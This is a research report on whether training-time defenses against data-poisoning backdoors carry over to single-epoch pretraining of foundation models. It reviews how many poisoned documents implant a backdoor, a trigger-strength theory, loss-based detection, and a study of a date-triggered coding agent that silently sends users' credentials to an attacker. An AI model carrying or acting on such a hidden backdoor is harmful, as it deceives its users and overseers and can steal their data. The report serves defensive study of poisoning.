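# Can training-time backdoor defenses work for single-epoch foundation-model pretraining?

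## Backdoors, training-time defenses and how foundation models are pretrained

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. It then produces the behavior the attacker chose, the payload. Attackers often plant backdoors through data poisoning, adding training examples that link the trigger to the payload. Some defenses change the training procedure so that a developer can train a clean model on data that may be poisoned.

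These training-time defenses were developed on small image classifiers. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents, are trained differently. Their training data is trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from the public web, and most of it is used only once. It is an open question whether the defenses can work in this setting, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

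### A harmless backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a mild backdoor in Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. A certain string of characters, the trigger, was meant to cause the payload, a switch from English to German. A poisoned document is any training document that the attacker wrote or altered to teach the model this switch.

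The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the model switches to German on 90 of 100 prompts that contain the trigger, the ASR is 90%. Souly and colleagues also measured how often the model stayed in English when the prompt had no trigger and when it had a string resembling the trigger. An attacker wants all three rates near 100%, because a model that switched to German at random would soon attract attention.

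Ordinary testing is a poor way to detect a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on poisoned and unpoisoned text. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

The amount of poison can be measured as a count of poisoned documents or as a poisoning rate, the poisoned share of all tokens. If an attacker gets 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each into a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the count is 1,000 and the rate is 0.001%. If the developer then doubles the corpus with clean text, the rate halves and the count stays the same. Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed rate, such as 0.1%. For a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, that would mean 6 million documents of this size, which few attackers could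 place. Against a large model, an attack that needs only a fixed count is far easier to mount than one that needs a fixed rate.

### Where a developer can defend

A developer can defend against backdoors by filtering the data before training, changing the training, or repairing and monitoring the finished model. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses on image classifiers, implements 32 defenses. By its classification, five work on the data before training, three work during training, and the other 24 work after training, either to find and remove backdoors or to screen inputs during use.

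In the classifier literature, a "pre-training" defense acts before any training, and a "post-training" defense acts after all of it. Language-model developers use the same words for two stages of training, and this report does the same from here on. Pretraining is the long first stage on raw text. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn the resulting model into an assistant or agent.

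Filtering and training-time defense also overlap more than they seem to. Wu and colleagues observe that training-stage methods generally detect poisoned samples and learn the model's weights together, or alternate between the two. Most training-time defenses therefore include a filter that uses evidence available only during training.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, made explicit the goal of training a clean model on poisoned data when the developer fully controls training but doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned or where the poison is. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) assumes the developer has the same control and also knows what kind of behavior the attacker wants, though not the trigger. Someone pretraining a general-purpose model on web text can't count on knowing what the attacker wants.

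### Training an image classifier

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each image carries one label, such as "ship" or "frog". Training goes like this:

1. The software draws a batch, say 100 images.
2. For each image the model outputs a probability for each of the ten classes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs a lot.
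3. The software averages the loss over the batch, computes how a small change in each weight would alter that average, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. This is one gradient step.
4. After 500 steps the model has seen every image once, which makes one epoch. The software reshuffles the images and starts again, typically for dozens of epochs.

This setup gives a defender two kinds of information with little extra work. The model trains on each image dozens of times, so the software can record how the loss on that image changes during training, which researchers call its loss dynamics. Each image also has one of ten labels, so if an attacker wants the trigger to produce "ship", the poisoned images will usually be concentrated under "ship".

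The four datasets in BackdoorBench are also small enough that a defense can train the model twice without much difficulty. They have between 39,209 and 100,000 training images, and the poisoning rates (here a share of images) run from 0.1% to 10%, which is 50 to 5,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10.

### Pretraining a language model

Nobody labels the text. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the correct answer is whatever token comes next in the document. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, write the loss on a document *x* of *n* tokens as

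loss(*x*) = −(1/*n*) · Σ log p(*x*ⱼ | *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁), summed over *j* = 1, …, *n*.

If the model gives each correct next token a probability of one quarter, the average loss per token is log 4, about 1.39. Each position has its own target, drawn from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and the document has no class label. A payload is a stretch of text, so there is no class such as "ship" whose examples a defender could inspect.

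*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, describes training a 7-billion-parameter model for one epoch on 5.93 trillion tokens, in batches of 4 million tokens. The model's context window, the longest stretch of text it handles at once, is 8,192 tokens, so a batch holds about 500 such stretches and the epoch takes nearly 1.5 million gradient steps. A typical web document appears in only one batch, so its loss is computed once, with the weights at that step, and it directly influences one gradient step. Training of the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, so that model was never trained on some of the corpus.

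Training then continues on a much smaller amount of selected data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 150 billion tokens in midtraining (a shorter stage on higher-quality text) and long-context training, then on 45 billion tokens in post-training. Post-training makes up less than 1% of all the tokens used in training. Text posted on the web by strangers enters mainly in the long first stage.

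The usual rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this ratio in 2022 with a model named Chinchilla. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens. Training takes about 6·*N*·*D* arithmetic operations for *N* parameters and *D* tokens. With *D* = 20*N*, that is 120·*N*², so doubling the number of parameters quadruples the computation.

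Developers often use far more training tokens than the rule suggests. Olmo 3's smaller model was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, presumably because extra training is worthwhile for a small model that is cheap to run. Many poisoning experiments stay near 20 tokens per parameter, so they mix the poison with much less clean text than a released model of the same size would be trained on.

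The idea that pretraining data is "read once" also needs a qualification. Most language models had a single epoch before 2024, according to Zuo and colleagues, but developers now give scarce, high-quality data several passes, and it is mainly the huge web corpora that get only one. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of up to 361 million parameters on repeated and fresh web text, and found that a token in its second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. If a developer already repeats data, a defense that needs to see each document twice may not require an extra pass. But the repeated data is curated, and an attacker's documents are more likely to be in the bulk web text that gets one pass.

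In single-epoch pretraining, a model trains on each document once, but it can train on the same trigger many times because the trigger appears in every document the attacker planted.

### The attacker and the developer

The attacker in this setting is an outsider who can put text on the public web and hope that a crawler collects it. Hu and colleagues give the attacker no access to the model's architecture, its tokenizer, the mixture of clean data, the optimizer settings or the way the developer will deploy the model. They assume only that the poisoned documents end up at random positions in the corpus. The attacker controls neither the order of the documents nor the training code, which rules out the stronger adversaries in parts of the classifier literature, who tamper with the training run or hand the victim a finished model.

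Poisoning pretraining data through the web looks practical. Earlier studies focused on established sources such as Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could do this at web scale by posting in public discussion interfaces on third-party pages. They also stress that crawling and data curation can keep posts out of a training corpus, so the number of documents an attacker writes is an upper limit on the number that reach it.

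The developer controls the rest of training, including which documents to keep, their order and weight, and the loss function, but does not know the trigger, the payload, or whether the corpus contains any poison.

### What it would mean for a defense to work

The modest standard is a lower ASR at a bearable cost. Wu and colleagues score this with a defense effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2.

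A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers the ASR from 95% to 5% while clean accuracy falls from 93% to 91% scores (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. The score seems a fair summary for a classifier, but it fits a foundation model badly because it weighs a point of accuracy the same as a point of ASR and ignores computation. The developer of an expensive model might well refuse a two-point loss in capability to remove a backdoor that may not exist.

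A low ASR per attempt can also make a defense look more effective than it is. Hu and colleagues count an attack on an agent as successful if any of 32 attempts at the same prompt produces the payload, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If a defense cuts the ASR to 1% per attempt, the attacker still has a more than one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once in 32 independent attempts.

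The demanding standard is a proven guarantee that no set of up to *k* poisoned documents, whatever they contain, could have changed a given output of the model. Unlike measured reductions in ASR, such a guarantee covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which adaptive attacks quickly defeat new defenses.

### The pessimistic argument

The case that training-time defenses cannot carry over to single-epoch pretraining rests on four premises.

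1. **Known defenses need a separation signal.** To treat poisoned samples differently, a defense needs some measurable quantity whose value differs between them and clean samples. Detectors have used the training loss, the activations inside the network, gradients, and the stability of predictions when the model changes.
2. **Those signals come from repeated passes and fixed labels.** Anti-Backdoor Learning, for instance, relies on the loss on poisoned images falling unusually fast over the first few epochs and on their tie to one target class. The same dependence shows up in text. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that a method which removes words strongly correlated with a label works only for classification, because it needs the labels.
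3. **A few hundred poisoned documents are enough, so a filter may miss almost none.** Souly and colleagues found 250 sufficient for a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Recall is the share of poisoned documents that a filter catches. If 250 suffice and the attacker plants 2,500, recall has to exceed 90%; if the attacker plants 25,000, it has to exceed 99%.
4. **Extra cost scales with the largest training runs.** Anything a defense does per document, or per gradient step, it does across the whole run. The main pretraining stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 45 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, and a defense that added a tenth to that would occupy the cluster for more than four extra days.

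The argument depends mainly on Premises 1 and 2, because the quantities that known defenses measure are unavailable without labels and repeated passes over the data. Premises 3 and 4 rule out the obvious alternatives. A rough substitute signal would miss too many poisoned documents, and a more accurate one would need additional passes, which would take too much compute.

Premise 2 looks like the weakest of the four, since it could fail if a single reading leaves enough of a trace in the loss, gradients or activations. Premise 3 depends on how far a result about simple payloads extends to harmful ones, and on the false-positive rate, the share of clean documents that a filter wrongly flags. A developer who can spare a lot of clean text can use a very strict filter. Even if all four premises hold, the argument applies only to defenses of the known kind, not to methods that treat every document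 alike or sort documents by source instead of by how the model responds to them. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with the number of documents an attacker needs.

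## How many poisoned documents are enough

Premise 3 holds only if a few hundred poisoned documents are still enough to implant a backdoor as the amount of clean text grows. The main evidence is a set of 72 pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, a much larger experiment than the one with their German-switching backdoor.

### Pretraining from scratch

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. To test whether the amount of clean text matters at a fixed model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and ran each of the resulting 24 setups with three random seeds.

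The backdoor made the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce random tokens, a denial-of-service attack that Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2024. The attack is fairly mild, but researchers can measure it at any point during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests becomes visible only after post-training, because a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet been taught to refuse and will continue a harmful prompt even without the trigger.

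To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(loss).

A text has a perplexity of 4 if each of its tokens has a probability of one quarter. Random tokens have very high perplexity because they are hard to predict from the preceding text. For 300 test prompts, the researchers generated continuations with and without the trigger and compared their perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

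With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack also worked with 500 documents but failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table shows this total as a share of each model's training data. Its last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need if success required the same poisoning rate as in the smallest model.

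| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The 13-billion-parameter model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. The backdoors also formed at about the same stage of training across model sizes. Halfway through a run with 500 poisoned documents, every model had seen roughly 250 of them, but the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The perplexity curves still rose together, and with 500 documents the ranges across seeds overlapped for all sizes.

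There are two possible explanations for why the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant as models and their datasets grow. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poison by more clean text. Alternatively, dilution may matter little. The runs on half and double the usual data favor the second explanation, because the attack was about as effective across a fourfold range of clean text with model size unchanged. A plausible reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model few examples of normal behavior after it. If so, a constant count may not hold for triggers that are common in ordinary text, since a larger corpus would contain more counterexamples. The experiments used unusual strings and don't test this.

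### Rate, count and gradient steps

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so for their finer comparisons Souly and colleagues returned to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and the switch from English to German. Pythia's developers published its intermediate checkpoints, including the optimizer state, so the team could resume the original training from the halfway point (after 71,000 of 143,000 batches) and add poisoned data from there.

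The experiments varied the share of poisoned samples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Multiplying the share by the frequency gives overall poisoning rates of 2% to 50% of samples, although the paper reports 0.1% to 5%. Either way, the poison was far denser than anything a web attacker could manage, and the runs were short, at most 300 steps.

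After seeing the same number of poisoned samples, models trained at different poisoning rates had about the same attack success rate (ASR), even though those trained at lower rates had seen much more clean text.

The model needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. If 500 poisoned samples all land in one batch, the software computes their gradients at the same weights and averages them with the rest of the batch into a single update. If they are spread evenly across five batches, the model takes five steps, and each later step corrects what the earlier ones left unlearned.

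They also trained three Pythia checkpoints, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, on only poisoned data, with the same learning rate for all three. Each reached a high attack success rate after about four batches of 1,024 samples, or roughly 4,000 poisoned samples, regardless of how much clean text it had already been trained on. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 250 documents in the other experiment, because the payload differs and a fully poisoned batch produces an unusually strong update. But the result shows that the number of poisoned samples alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds.

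For poison from the web, it hardly matters whether we count poisoned documents or the gradient steps that contain them. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random over the nearly 1.5 million gradient steps of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, there would be only about a 2% chance that any two shared a batch, so the two counts would almost certainly be the same. But if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned steps, a defender might weaken it by packing documents from the same doubtful source into a few batches, as long as the extra density did not make each step much more effective.

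### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to allow a wider test of dilution. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They trained for one epoch on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples and found that the number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. For the switch to German, GPT-3.5-turbo passed an ASR of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

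The researchers then searched by computer for short formulas that fit the results. For Llama they obtained

ASR = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*k*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The dependence on *n* is real but tiny, because *k* grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. For the Pythia pretraining runs, the best formula had no dependence on dataset size at all. The authors warn that many other formulas could fit the same range, so it would be unwise to use these to extrapolate to trillions of tokens.

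The fine-tuning runs also show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training setup. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed about 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples mostly changed the number by a smaller factor. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes as clean data grows if the learning rate and payload stay fixed, not that 250 is a universal threshold.

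The order of the data also matters. When the researchers put all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the model needed more of it after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. The clean data provided some protection, which the researchers say they can't explain well. This seems at odds with the results for the Pythia checkpoints, which were equally easy to poison early and late. Neither case is typical of web poisoning, where poisoned documents appear at random positions. For random positions, the results consistently suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

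### A theory of trigger strength

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) explains mathematically why a small amount of poison can have a large effect. It studies the "budget curve", which gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen attack success rate (ASR) when the attacker controls a fraction π of the data. Trigger strength, α, is how far the trigger shifts an input. For an image, a larger α would mean a more visible pattern.

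The model is small enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts each by α in a fixed direction, and gives them the label of the other class. The paper compares two versions of the learner, a single artificial neuron.

In the first version the neuron is linear, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. This models a network whose internal features stay fixed during training. Poisoning gives the neuron a weight in the trigger's direction that is proportional to π·α. The trigger shifts an input by α, so it shifts the output by an amount proportional to π·α². To keep the attack equally strong as π shrinks, the attacker must keep π·α² constant, so α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2).

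In the second version, the neuron also has a squared term, and the direction it responds to lines up with the trigger. This models a network that learns its features from data. The poison now creates a trigger detector whose coefficient is proportional to π·α². Squaring a triggered input contributes another factor of α², so the output shifts in proportion to π·α⁴. To keep that shift constant as π changes, the attacker needs α ∝ π^(−1/4).

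If the attacker's share of the data, π, falls by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to 0.0001%, the linear learner needs a trigger 100 times as strong, while the feature learner needs one only 10 times as strong. For both learners, accuracy on clean data is unchanged to first order in π, so a small amount of poison barely affects ordinary test results.

Seddik and Seddik fitted budget curves on synthetic data and on data modeled on three image datasets. The slopes agreed with the exponents, at close to −1/4 for the feature learner and −1/2 for the linear one. When the task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the feature learner and 15% against the linear one. Backdooring a conventional neural network also took a weaker trigger when the network learned features than when its features were frozen.

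The paper presents its result as the theoretical counterpart of the constant document count in language models, which I think claims too much. In a language model the trigger is a fixed string, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen it for the larger models. But if α stays fixed in the theory, π must too, because π·α² and π·α⁴ then change only through π. A constant fraction of a growing corpus is a growing number of documents, so for a fixed trigger the theory implies a constant poisoning rate, which the pretraining experiments contradict.

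Suppose two classes are far enough apart for a clean classifier to be 93% accurate, and a trigger is strong enough for an ASR of 90%. The fraction of the corpus made up by 250 poisoned documents is 21.7 times smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 600-million-parameter model. If the poison fraction in the example falls by that factor and the trigger stays the same, the formula for rare poison gives an ASR of about 15% for both the linear learner and the feature learner. To restore 90%, the attacker would need a trigger 4.7 times as strong against the linear learner and 2.2 times as strong against the feature learner. In the real pretraining runs, however, the ASR held up with no change to the trigger.

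The theory cannot predict a constant number of poisoned documents because its neuron minimizes the average loss over an infinite population, so only the fraction of poison enters the equations. It does not model individual documents or a sequence of gradient steps, which seem to be what matters in the Pythia experiments. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite samples to future work, and their budget-curve experiments stop at 1% poison, about 6,000 times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter run. The theory does explain why an estimate based on fixed features would overstate the trigger strength an attacker needs, which is useful for classifiers and images, where strength has a clear meaning.

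### A more complicated payload

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what a real attacker might want than simple behaviors such as writing gibberish or switching languages. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, to act as a software-engineering agent that issues shell commands. When the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the backdoored agent carried out the user's request but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning it in its reply. The attacker in this study publishes the model and controls its training, and so has much more power than someone who posts text on the web. Still, the study includes one of the more careful tests of whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

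The team trained 161 models, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with 750 or fewer poisoned examples met that threshold, even when 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

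Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples decides whether the backdoor installs and that the poison share shows "no steady trend". But in their runs, success generally rose with the share. The backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs with a share below 15% and in 21 of the 24 runs with a share above 55%. The one dip was from 22 of 48 runs at shares of 25% to 35% to 6 of 17 at 35% to 45%. A general rise is expected when the benign data varies only fourfold, because runs with more poisoned examples then tend to have a higher share as well. The failures at 49% are better evidence that the count matters than the uneven trend is. The fine-tuning runs on Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, where clean data varied a hundredfold, are a stronger test of whether a much larger clean dataset would protect the model.

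The number of poisoned documents also doesn't fully determine whether an attack succeeds. In one setup with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007. An attacker who exceeds the usual number can still fail by chance, and a developer who looks only at the overall training loss can't tell which of the four models have a working backdoor.

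Benign examples did affect whether the payload stayed hidden without the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors produced the payload on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. An attacker poisoning web data would avoid this problem, because clean documents will always vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Clean text may therefore help conceal a backdoor that it fails to weaken, and later evidence suggests that diluting poison with clean text can sometimes even strengthen it.

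The higher threshold may be due to the more complicated payload, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to tell. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German from fewer than 100 examples, and the agent needed roughly ten times as many. The models, fine-tuning methods and learning rates all differed, and Pallakonda and colleagues made two passes over their data. Poison also made up a large part of most batches, which is the condition under which Pythia needed more poisoned samples. Planting simple and complicated payloads in the same model with the same settings would help isolate the effect of complexity. Souly and colleagues leave to future work whether the required number grows with the complexity of the behavior, and the agentic backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining provide some evidence on this question.

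### Constant count and any count

An attack that needs a constant number of poisoned documents still fails if it has too few. In the pretraining experiments, 100 documents were too few at every model size. For the gibberish payload, the threshold lies between 100 and 250, so a filter that left fewer than 100 poisoned documents in the corpus would probably have defeated that attack.

A filter needs recall above 1 − *T*/*P*, where *T* is this threshold and *P* is the number of documents planted. If the attacker plants 1,000 documents, recall has to exceed 90% when the threshold is 100, but only 25% when it is 750, as in the agent experiment. Even a mediocre filter might therefore be useful against a complicated payload. The advantage shrinks if the attacker plants 10,000 documents, because the two figures rise to 99% and 92.5%.

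The number of documents an attacker can place therefore matters as much as the number they need. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. The same share of 260 billion tokens would be more than 400,000 documents of 1,680 tokens, and a filter would need a recall of about 99.98% to leave fewer than 100. That is an extreme case. Someone who can get a few hundred posts past a crawler and the developer's data curation is much closer to the threshold, so whether the attack needs 100 or 750 documents could determine whether it succeeds.

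A constant count also makes poison rarer as the corpus grows. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents are about one in 48,000 for the smallest model and one in a million for the largest. A filter with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 12,000 clean documents in the first case and 260,000 in the second. Deleting them would remove the same 0.1% of the corpus either way, but checking flagged documents by hand would mean reading over 20 times as many for the largest model, to look for the same 250 poisoned ones.

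The largest uncertainty is whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at the scale of real training runs. The experiments stop at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, and none used more than about 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 850 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly across that model's main pretraining stage, almost 6,000 clean gradient steps would separate each from the next. In the Pythia experiments, the attack success rate slowly fell when training continued on clean text for 1,700 steps or more. A model might therefore forget much of what it learned from one poisoned document before training on the next, and the attacker would then need more documents. But the from-scratch runs show no sign of this up to 260 billion tokens, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

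## What the loss on a document reveals in one pass

Premise 2 is that the signals behind known defenses depend on repeated passes and fixed labels. The loss is the natural signal to test this on, because training already computes it for every document. Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the three training-stage defenses in BackdoorBench, also uses the loss.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning step by step

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and recorded the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For every attack, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for more effective attacks. They attribute this to the trigger being one easy pattern that always comes with the same label, while telling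 ships from frogs takes longer to learn.

An obvious defense is to delete the images with the lowest loss after, say, five epochs. Li and colleagues found two problems with it. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the ones left behind can be enough. Waiting longer makes the filter worse, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too. Their method therefore widens the gap artificially and then uses the images it catches to undo the backdoor:

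1. For the first 20 epochs, the model trains on all images with a modified loss, the average of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ. Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on an image and γ is a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct label. Above the threshold, training is normal. Below it, the sign flips and the gradient step pushes the loss back up. This "local gradient ascent" holds clean images near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images drops so quickly that they escape below it.
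2. The software ranks all images by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.
3. The model trains for 60 more epochs on the full dataset with the ordinary loss, to recover its accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, at a much lower learning rate, the model minimizes

   (average ℓ over the other images) − (average ℓ over the isolated images).

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the attacker's label on the isolated images, so it unlearns the link between trigger and label.

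The table gives the averages for each dataset, again with 10% of the images poisoned.

| Dataset | Attacks | ASR, no defense | ASR, defended | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.6% | 6.0% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

Some results were weaker than the averages. An attack that builds its trigger by mixing ordinary image features still had an ASR of 30% on CIFAR-10, and one that blends a faint pattern over the whole image still had 16% to 25%, depending on the dataset.

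Most of the separation comes from the modified loss. Li and colleagues measured what share of the isolated CIFAR-10 images were poisoned under the BadNets attack, which stamps a small patch on the image. With ordinary training, 26% were poisoned, not much better than the 10% a random pick would give. With local gradient ascent, 100% were poisoned.

The last step matters even more for language models, because it can work with very low recall. The 500 isolated images include at most a tenth of the 5,000 poisoned ones. When Li and colleagues deleted those 500 and retrained from scratch, the ASR stayed at 100%. When they ran gradient ascent on the same images, it fell to 3%. The 90% and 99% recall figures behind Premise 3 assume that the developer deletes what the filter finds. A developer who can instead unlearn from a sample of the poison may need far lower recall, provided that nearly everything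 in the sample is poison.

But the sample exists only because the model has already trained on each image 20 times. Li and colleagues also tried isolating after 10, 30 and 40 epochs, with broadly similar results, so even their earliest attempt came after the model had seen every image ten times. They state that a defender can identify poisoned examples by their low loss only once the model has learned them.

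### When poison is not learned faster

In later tests, the fast-learning pattern was common but unreliable. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues compared loss curves on CIFAR-10 for three attacks while varying the poisoning rate and trigger strength. The loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the difference grew with both.

BadNets was the exception. The loss on its poisoned images fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, yet the backdoor worked well by the end of training. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause was data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips training images to make them more varied and can easily disturb a small patch. That would also explain why BadNets looked so easy to Li and colleagues, who used no augmentation during the isolation stage. Adding augmentation, a routine change to training, apparently reversed the signal.

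The poisoning rate can have an equally abrupt effect. Wu and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning against an attack that leaves every label correct. All 500 images it isolated were poisoned when 10% of the images were poisoned, but none were at 5%, so the unlearning stage had only clean images. Even 5% is about 30,000 times the share of poison in the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues.

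*CleanCLIP* (2023), which studies models that learn to match images with captions, comes much closer to realistic poisoning rates. It reports pretraining on 1.5 million image–caption pairs, of which 75, 300 or 1,000 were poisoned. The lowest rate, 0.005%, is near the rate in the smallest model of Souly and colleagues. The model learned to match poisoned images to their captions early in training, and on average these pairs had clearly higher match scores than clean ones. *CleanCLIP* tested this difference as a detector by treating the 10% of pairs with the highest match scores at a given epoch as poisoned, but no single epoch worked well for all three amounts of poison. A defender who doesn't know how much poison there is therefore doesn't know which epoch to use. The method also discards about 150,000 pairs to remove at most 1,000 poisoned ones.

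Poisoned text can also be quick to learn. *Setting the Trap* (2023) describes small sentiment classifiers trained on the internal layers of RoBERTa, a language model, with 5% of the training sentences poisoned. Classifiers that used only the lowest four layers overfitted the poisoned examples by about step 500, after processing roughly 800 of them at 32 examples per step. The setting is too different from pretraining for a direct comparison, but an attack with 250 documents contains fewer poisoned examples than that in total.

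### One reading, one number

Anti-Backdoor Learning ranks an image *x* by ℓ(θ₂₀, *x*), its loss under model weights θ₂₀ that have already trained on *x* for 20 epochs. In a single pass, the developer gets only ℓ(θ*ₜ*, *x*), the loss on a document *x* under the weights θ*ₜ* just before the one step *t* that trains on it. This loss measures how predictable the document was before the model trained on it, but it can't show how fast the model learns from the document, because that takes at least two measurements.

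Other loss-based signals have the same problem. Wu and colleagues also counted forgetting events, which take two epochs to observe because the model must classify an image correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. Poisoned images had fewer of these events than clean ones when the trigger was strong and the poisoning rate was high.

A developer could score each document a second time just after training on it, but this would require another forward pass over the corpus. The second score would probably add little information, because each document shares its gradient step with hundreds of others and its loss would barely change.

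Some documents do get more than one reading. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, describes a pretraining corpus in which documents duplicated across web crawls got extra weight, up to ten for those with more than 1,000 duplicates. A developer could compare the loss on the first reading of such a document with the loss on later ones. But an attacker's new post would normally have no duplicates, so it would get no extra weight.

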